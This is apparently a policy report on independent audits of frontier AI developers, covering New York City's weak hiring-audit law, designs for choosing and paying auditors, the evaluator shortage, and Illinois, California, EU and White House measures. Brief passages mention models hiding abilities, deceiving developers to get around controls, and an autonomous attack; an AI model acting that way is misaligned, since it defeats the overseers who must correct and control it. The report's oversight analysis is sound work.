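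Researchers found few audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to job applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had an audit report, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them used software to track job applications.

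These figures don't prove that most employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet that definition. Two employers could use the same software to rank applicants, and only the one that admitted relying mainly on the ranking would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such a tool, believes the law doesn't apply to it, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

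Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly. A published audit with poor results could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. The fines are at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year.

In 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, the usual warning level. The tools may treat groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

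Gerchick and colleagues also found that the audit data lacked the race or sex of many applicants, which could hide impact ratios below 0.8. For example, if a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.84. But if another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool selected four of them, the true ratio is about 0.77. The researchers had trouble keeping track of the audits because the city has no central collection and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

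#### What state reviewers found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while state reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether employers had broken the law.

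The department relied mostly on complaints. It testified to the city council that it hadn't received a significant number of them and would continue with an "education-first approach". But when the state's reviewers made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls went to the wrong place instead of the department. Many applicants also wouldn't know that software had rejected them. The lack of complaints was therefore almost no evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

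New York's experience is a reason to be sceptical of weak mandates, but it offers little evidence of how well a strong one would work. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, choose their auditors and publish the results wherever they liked. A law for frontier developers could avoid the first problem by defining who must have an audit by a criterion that outsiders can check, such as the amount of computing power used in training. It should also require developers to send every report, including unfavourable ones, to a public register.

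### The designs on offer

There are at least six ways to arrange AI audits, and a government could combine several of them.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company choice with conflict rules | The developer | The developer | The White House accord, though it says little about conflicts |
| Random assignment | A regulator or other outside body | The developer or a common fund | The Gujarat experiment |
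| A pool funded by a levy | Whoever runs the pool | All developers, through the levy | The levy for the PCAOB, though that pays for inspecting auditors |
| Insurer demand | The insurer, or the developer from the insurer's list | The insurer or the developer | AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents |
| Accredited private firms | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company | ISO/IEC 42001 certification |
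| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | Britain's AI Security Institute |

#### Company choice with conflict rules

Letting the developer choose its auditor is the easiest design to start with, because it needs no new law or institution. A developer also knows which outsiders understand its systems and can begin work with them quickly. Most of the deep assessments in 2026 happened this way, including METR's at Anthropic.

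Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would reduce the conflict. Auditors' pay couldn't depend on the result, and audit firms couldn't sell consulting to the companies they audit. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in those companies, and people moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before working on an audit. Since many experts own shares in AI developers, and former employees of private companies often can't sell theirs quickly, the rules would let some of these experts help with an audit if they disclosed their shares.

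In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. Frontier AI evaluators would find this standard rule hard to follow. An evaluator that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and at least 11 to get below 10%. Frontier evaluators would therefore need other work, donations or a looser rule.

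The accord doesn't settle who should choose, pay or check the auditor. Desai points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could fulfil the pledge by hiring either a rigorous critic or a friendly consultant.

Regular changes of auditor might help. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the SEC supported making them compulsory after Enron, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Gujarat required them, and its auditors still wrote false reports. A fixed multi-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel after a bad report might do more, because it would remove the immediate threat of losing the work, though the auditor would still have to think about winning its next client.

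#### Random assignment

When auditors are assigned at random, companies can't choose a lenient one, and auditors have little reason to build a reputation for leniency because it can't get them any work.

Random assignment works best when there are many similar auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, all certified to make the same measurements. Frontier AI has only a handful of specialised evaluators, and sending a biosecurity team to study a model's internal computations would make no sense. An outside body could keep a list of qualified teams for each type of audit and draw one at random. The developer could object to a team only because of a documented conflict or security problem, and the body would publish how often each developer objected. If only one team is qualified for a job, though, drawing at random can't make the audit more independent.

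#### A pool funded by a levy

Under this design, every developer pays into a fund and an outside body hires the auditors. Developers can't save money by choosing a cheap audit, and careless developers can't avoid paying for oversight while their careful competitors pay. Current rough estimates put the cost of six audits a year at AAL-2, the second of the four proposed assurance levels, at $6 million or more. That is about 2% of what the PCAOB collects in a year, so money isn't the main obstacle.

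Developers are unlikely to give up control of the budget voluntarily, so a lasting levy would probably need a law. Whoever runs the fund could also cut the money or direct it away from awkward subjects. The PCAOB's levy fell by 18.4% in 2026. To guard against this kind of pressure, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors to have several sources of money, many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and more than one government with the power to appoint and remove members. Sharing that power would protect the body from any single government, but could also make it slow to reach agreement.

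#### Insurer demand

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a better reason than the developer to want an accurate audit. An insurer can also charge careful companies less without waiting for a new law.

But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million, and the developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the expected payout is only $50,000. An AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for one because of that risk alone.

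Insurance therefore seems more useful for ordinary failures, such as an agent that pays false refunds, than for catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction and report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI altogether. An insurer with a small market share might also accept a weak audit to win customers.

#### Accredited private firms

Accreditation means a recognised body has checked an audit firm's competence and procedures. That body can also suspend a firm that performs badly. Private firms can grow quickly when demand rises, and many already have methods for handling confidential material, keeping records and reviewing each other's work.

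Accreditation sets a useful minimum standard but does little about the conflict of interest, because the audited company usually still chooses and pays the audit firm. Accreditation bodies also charge fees to the firms they check, which gives them a similar conflict. It would be better to combine accreditation with one of the other ways of choosing the auditor.

#### Government institutes

A public institute can't lose a contract by publishing bad news. It may also have secret intelligence about attackers or weapons that no private evaluator could get. In January 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, much more than the leading nonprofits.

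But governments have conflicts of interest too. They buy AI for their armed forces, want their national companies to succeed, and can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. The American institute is much smaller than the British one. Developers may also refuse to share secrets with a foreign government, and laws on moving data abroad can restrict what they share. For example, China requires companies to store some important data inside the country.

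Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both nonprofit and commercial, because they doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise, capacity or speed. That seems right for most of the detailed work, but a public body, or a nonprofit with legal powers like the PCAOB, could choose the auditors and judge whether their work was good enough. Such a nonprofit can also pay better than most government jobs. The PCAOB's chair should earn about $323,000 in 2026, even after a 52% pay cut.

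For frontier developers, the best long-term arrangement seems to be for a levy to fund accredited private audit teams, an outside body to assign them, and a government institute to recheck some of their work and handle secret material. A similar system worked in Gujarat. While developers still choose their own auditors, they could fix the fee in advance, have their independent directors hire the auditor, and publish their reasons whenever they replace one.

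### Who is qualified

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on an older standard for certifying management systems, adding requirements specific to AI, including what auditors need to know. The older standard bars certification bodies from selling advice on the kind of management system they certify. A certificate from an accredited body therefore gives customers some reason to believe that the auditor was competent and reasonably impartial.

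But the standard covers auditing management systems. An accredited body could be very good at checking whether a company reviews its risks every year and still have nobody who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Desai, whose own firm is accredited, says that an AI audit needs skills from both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

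Frontier audits need separate credentials. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors first qualify in the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, after which they could specialise in subjects such as biosecurity or information security. People without credentials could still do limited technical work, which is important because some of the best people for a narrow test may never have thought of themselves as auditors. State governments have also started to consider auditor credentials, as with California's auditor registry and Virginia's study of licensing.

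### Too few evaluators

In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20, though both may have grown since. If each of the six companies in the accord wanted a team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people. At the low end of those estimates, METR and Apollo had 36 staff between them, including those who don't evaluate models. Chiodo's standard, that an audit team should match the development team role for role, would require far more people.

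Random assignment and regular rechecks would add to the shortage. They might also make the job more attractive, because a guaranteed fee and secure access would let evaluators hire people for longer than one project. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed, probably because it paid better.

University researchers are the most obvious source of new evaluators. Many already have the technical skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training them to do audits alongside their research. They would need conflict-of-interest rules for cases such as a doctoral student who audits a company and applies for a job there soon after. Large accounting or consulting firms could also lead an audit and hire small specialist groups for the difficult tests. That works only if the final report includes the specialists' findings unaltered, so it should name the specialists and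 let them state any disagreement.

Legal risk could reduce the supply of audits. An evaluator with 20 employees can't easily survive a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a bad report, so it might avoid the most dangerous models, where an audit would be most useful. A law could protect auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted methods. It shouldn't protect careless ones, because people harmed by a model might then be unable to hold either the developer or the auditor responsible.

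### How evaluators earn their money

Outside evaluators generally get their money from a mix of donations and payments from developers. METR relies on donations and accepts free use of developers' models. Apollo Research began with philanthropic grants, and readers of its coming reports on OpenAI should check whether OpenAI paid for the work. Commercial firms such as Schellman and Accenture depend on client fees. AIUC sells certificates and insurance, so it earns money from certifying an AI agent but may lose some if the agent causes harm.

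An auditor funded by donations isn't paid by the company it audits, but its donors' views may still bias it. A group whose donors worry about AI catastrophes may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a dull one. Donors can also lose interest, which makes donations a poor basis for a service that governments and customers rely on every year. METR depends on developers for access, which may partly offset any tendency to exaggerate, but opposite pressures don't necessarily produce accurate reports. Evaluators should disclose their main donors as well as their clients.

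The people who argue about these designs often have something to gain from them. Desai calls for accreditation and minimum qualifications, and her article states that Schellman sells the services she describes. The AIUC staff who co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues have a similar interest in its case for insurers. DLA Piper warns employers of tougher enforcement in New York and offers to help them comply. The study by Gerchick and colleagues has six authors, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger protection against discrimination.

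None of this makes them wrong, and people who have never done an audit would probably design a worse system. Their interests matter most for claims that nobody can check yet, such as how much safer accreditation or insurance would make frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence on alternative ways to pay auditors and don't recommend a particular one, but they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. A small trial could provide some evidence. Several developers could pay the same fee into a common fund, let an outside body assign the evaluators for half of their next assessments, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests in both halves.

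## What do laws and official agreements require?

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most other official measures require less. California and New York make developers disclose whether outsiders helped to assess their models, and the White House accord relies on promises.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that the state enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

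The law, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release and report serious incidents. The audit duty covers only "large" frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

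A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and not need an audit until after its revenue first passed $500 million. If that happened in 2028, the company would qualify in January 2029 and have to hire an auditor from about April.

Summaries of the law differ on when it starts. The law firm Cooley gives 1 January 2028 for the whole Act, but the statute has several start dates:

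| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, incident reports, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, whistleblower protections and annual disclosure statements |
| 1 January 2028 | Written safety frameworks and annual audits (or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later, for the audits) |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's annual reports on incidents |

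The first audit results may come well after January 2028, because the Act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit.

#### What the auditor has to judge

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Section 10 requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

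The framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal deployment, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will delay a release only if a model helps novices complete nine in ten steps of making a weapon. The auditor has to check that the developer ran the test and followed its own rule, but doesn't have to decide whether nine in ten was a sensible limit.

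Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could give the auditor more to do. An auditor might have to compare a statement like Anthropic's in August, about how much AI was speeding up its research, with the company's private estimate. The Act protects statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, probably including that one.

The Act requires an audit only of compliance with section 10, though Levi et al. and Cooley both describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents (section 15) or the whistleblower protections (section 20), so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had hidden an incident. Legislators may have meant the audit to cover more, since a clause about equivalent federal laws mentions audits of incident reporting. The state could settle the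 audit's scope with a short amendment.

#### Access and conflicts of interest

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are appropriate for the most sensitive secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to document a finding.

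"Materials" most naturally means documents and records. An auditor who wanted to test an unreleased model, or talk to engineers without their manager present, would have to argue that the word covers this. The Act also doesn't specify how deep the audit should go, so a company might comply with an audit close to AAL-1, the lowest of the proposed assurance levels.

Under the Act, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that led to many false reports in Gujarat. The Act sets no waiting period for staff who move between the two, and it doesn't expressly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, the largest user of Claude Code, could audit Anthropic.

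The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. There are no agreed standards for frontier audits yet, so the first auditors will have to write some of them.

#### The summary, the report and the state's copy

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted version of the report, and send the same redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too.

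The developer can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act doesn't give auditors a right to tell the public whether the redactions matter, though METR has one under its agreement with Anthropic.

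The Act's biggest weakness seems to be that the attorney general, who alone can enforce it, would have to start from a report that the company had edited. An investigation or lawsuit might produce the full version. The Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so Illinois could require developers to hand them over without making them public.

The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At the rough prices given earlier, an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a company could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. Few large companies would want the bad publicity, though, and skipping another audit would cost more.

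### A duty to be audited and a duty to disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by stating that it used none. A statement that "an external team tested the model" could describe anything from three days of testing through a chat window to four months of work inside the company.

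Illinois requires this disclosure as well as the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says that California and New York law have no equivalent to the audit requirement.

| Measure | Must an outsider examine the developer or its models? | Must the developer disclose outsiders' role? | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
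| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Yes | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | No, certification is voluntary | Not its subject | None |
| California AB 1405 | No, it concerns a register of auditors | Not its subject | None |
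| Virginia HB 797 | No, it concerns the licensing of auditors | Not its subject | None |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Usually, for the riskiest models of companies that follow the Code | Yes, to the regulator | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

Sources give different thresholds for New York's law. Levi and colleagues report that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train and defines catastrophic risk by harm to 100 people. Those figures probably come from the law's original version, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions in New York's amended act.

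An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the expert report that shaped the law. That report called transparency alone "insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's record of distorting evidence.

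ARI's criticism seems right, but a disclosure requirement still lets customers see which developers used outside evaluators. California could make the disclosures more useful by requiring the details that audit cards cover, such as who the evaluators were and what access they had.

#### Registers and licences

Three measures in the table deal with who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had some protection in lawsuits. This would have rewarded companies that volunteered for checks, but it would also have made lenient certifiers very attractive, because their certificates would have given the same protection as those from strict certifiers.

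AB 1405, from the same year, is about a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help most where nobody tracks who has audited what, as happened in New York City. Listing auditors doesn't show that they're competent, but a licence can require evidence of competence. Virginia's HB 797 led the state to study licensing.

Licensing auditors of frontier AI systems now would probably be premature, because there is no settled body of knowledge to test them on and only a few hundred people do the work. A register requiring auditors to disclose their clients, owners and past audits could start now, and states could add exams later for narrower jobs such as bias audits.

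#### Europe

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers have to test such models and reduce the risks, but the Act itself doesn't require them to use outsiders.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice as a way to show compliance. Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or they have searched in good time and found nobody suitable. Companies may use the second exception fairly often because so few evaluators are available. The requirement concerns tests of a model, so an evaluator can fulfil it without checking whether the company follows its own safety policies, which an Illinois auditor must check.

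Cooley also compares the Illinois audits with the assessments that the AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems, but companies can carry out many of those assessments themselves. A closer precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms undergo independent audits.

### When the reporting clock starts

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", while California allows 15 days. How strict these rules are depends more on how they define an incident than on the deadline.

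An Illinois law requires developers to tell the state about four kinds of incident: theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model that results in death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a spy copied a frontier model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would have no duty under this law to report it.

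The Hugging Face attack fell below California's very similar threshold, so the 72-hour reporting requirement probably would not have covered it either, unless officials decided that the models had deceived OpenAI.

The form is sensible. A developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and can amend the report later. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause within three days, a requirement that would encourage guesses like the one Anthropic withdrew in September. In Illinois, members of the public can also report incidents, but the state doesn't have to review their reports.

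### Turning the state laws into real checks

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, which Ziosi co-wrote, examines how states could implement such laws. It describes SB 53's approach as "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims. The report identifies three early choices that will shape how well this works: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

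The choice of companies needs regular review because a fixed computing threshold covers less over time. If better methods keep halving computing needs about every eight months, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in 16 months. The law would then no longer cover it, even though its abilities would be the same. Lowering the threshold to include it would also bring in companies whose models are far behind the frontier, so a test based partly on abilities might work better.

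The level of detail in companies' frameworks determines what anyone can verify. A company can hardly break a promise to "test regularly for dangerous biology skills," but an auditor can check a promise to "run these three tests on every model trained with four times the computing power of the last one tested." Illinois and California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Regulators could publish a minimum level of detail and ask companies to justify anything less.

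If states lower their thresholds for reporting incidents, as they probably should, sorting the reports will become important. A state could read every report for signs that other companies have the same problem, but investigate only those involving real victims, stolen model weights or a model that got past its controls. Otherwise, a small staff might spend its time on minor incidents, such as rude replies from chatbots.

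The Carnegie report also says that California will need a stronger supply of evaluators, enough information about serious incidents and a response to AI that could fully automate AI research. Existing laws help a little with the last of these. Large developers in California and Illinois must send officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In Illinois this duty is in section 10, so from 2028 an auditor will have to check that the company fulfilled it. California has no such auditor, so its officials would have to find any omissions themselves.

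### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, but later reports name SpaceX in place of xAI.

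The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

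This closely follows the layers of risk control that banks and other large companies already use. It also gives the outsider a way to reach the directors, which many earlier AI evaluations lacked.

The accord originally had no dates. Stan reports that the companies agreed on some after meeting the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
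|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The order is a bit odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but would then be reviewing its own advice. Since the audits have no deadline, the directors may hold their first meeting without findings to discuss.

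As Desai points out, the four layers don't define what makes an auditor independent. They also don't specify which models the auditor examines, what access it gets or what standard it applies. The auditor's report has to go to the board committee, but it doesn't have to go to the public or the government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. State law may fill a small part of this gap. California already bans frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois will from January. A company could ignore the accord without breaking those laws, but might break them by falsely announcing that an auditor had approved its controls.

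The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves room for future laws. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the voluntary approach a positive step in many ways but agrees that it leaves questions unanswered.

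The accord is better than nothing, mainly because it commits Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as well as the companies that had already invited evaluators in. Its value will depend on details that each company can decide alone. The simplest improvement would be for all six companies to publish their auditor's name, scope, access and fee when they announce the appointment.

### Government testing before release

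The June executive order that led to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse also includes a voluntary framework for the government to review frontier models. The administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to publish it and objected to a secret process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

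The government needs to keep test questions and classified knowledge secret, but it could safely publish the rules of the process: which models it reviews, how long it has to review them, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Without these rules, outsiders can't tell whether a review was a serious test or a formality, or whether agencies may use a model's hacking skills for themselves before its public release.

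Voluntary testing was under way before the order. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body. Microsoft signed a similar but broader agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day.

In December, Microsoft called for the tests to become compulsory. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments test the most advanced models before release, in addition to companies' own evaluations and independent assessments, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments would build on industry practice but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft has some credibility in asking for this because it develops AI models itself, although a rule limited to the most advanced models might apply mostly to its competitors.

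Making tests compulsory would prevent a company in a hurry from declining them. These tests wouldn't replace an audit, because testers who receive a model shortly before release learn little about how the company uses it internally. If the testers couldn't delay a release, the company could also go ahead after a bad result. Microsoft's proposal would be stronger if it included an explicit power to delay releases and a deadline for the government, so that a slow review couldn't block a safe model indefinitely.

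### Congress

The United States has no federal law requiring audits of frontier developers. The proposals before Congress include the FRONTIER Act and a draft called the Great American AI Act, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Duball reported in September that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the House AI task force's earlier proposals "obsolete" and called consensus "elusive".

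Supporters of binding rules want different things. Microsoft wants compulsory government tests. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants regulation and strong legal liability, so that developers pay for the harm they cause. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described the accord as only the start of what the companies would do, which is not a call for a law.

A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is already testing liability under California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Lawsuits can make companies more careful, but they also affect audits. Cooley warns that an audit's findings may become evidence against the company, and advises developers to review how legal privilege applies. A company that follows this advice too eagerly could share less information with its auditor.

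For auditing, the most important part of any federal bill may be its effect on state law. Members of Congress have tried before to override state rules on AI. A federal law that overrode them without requiring audits would end Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit in 2028. Illinois will let developers follow a federal standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard requires similar incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as the state's.
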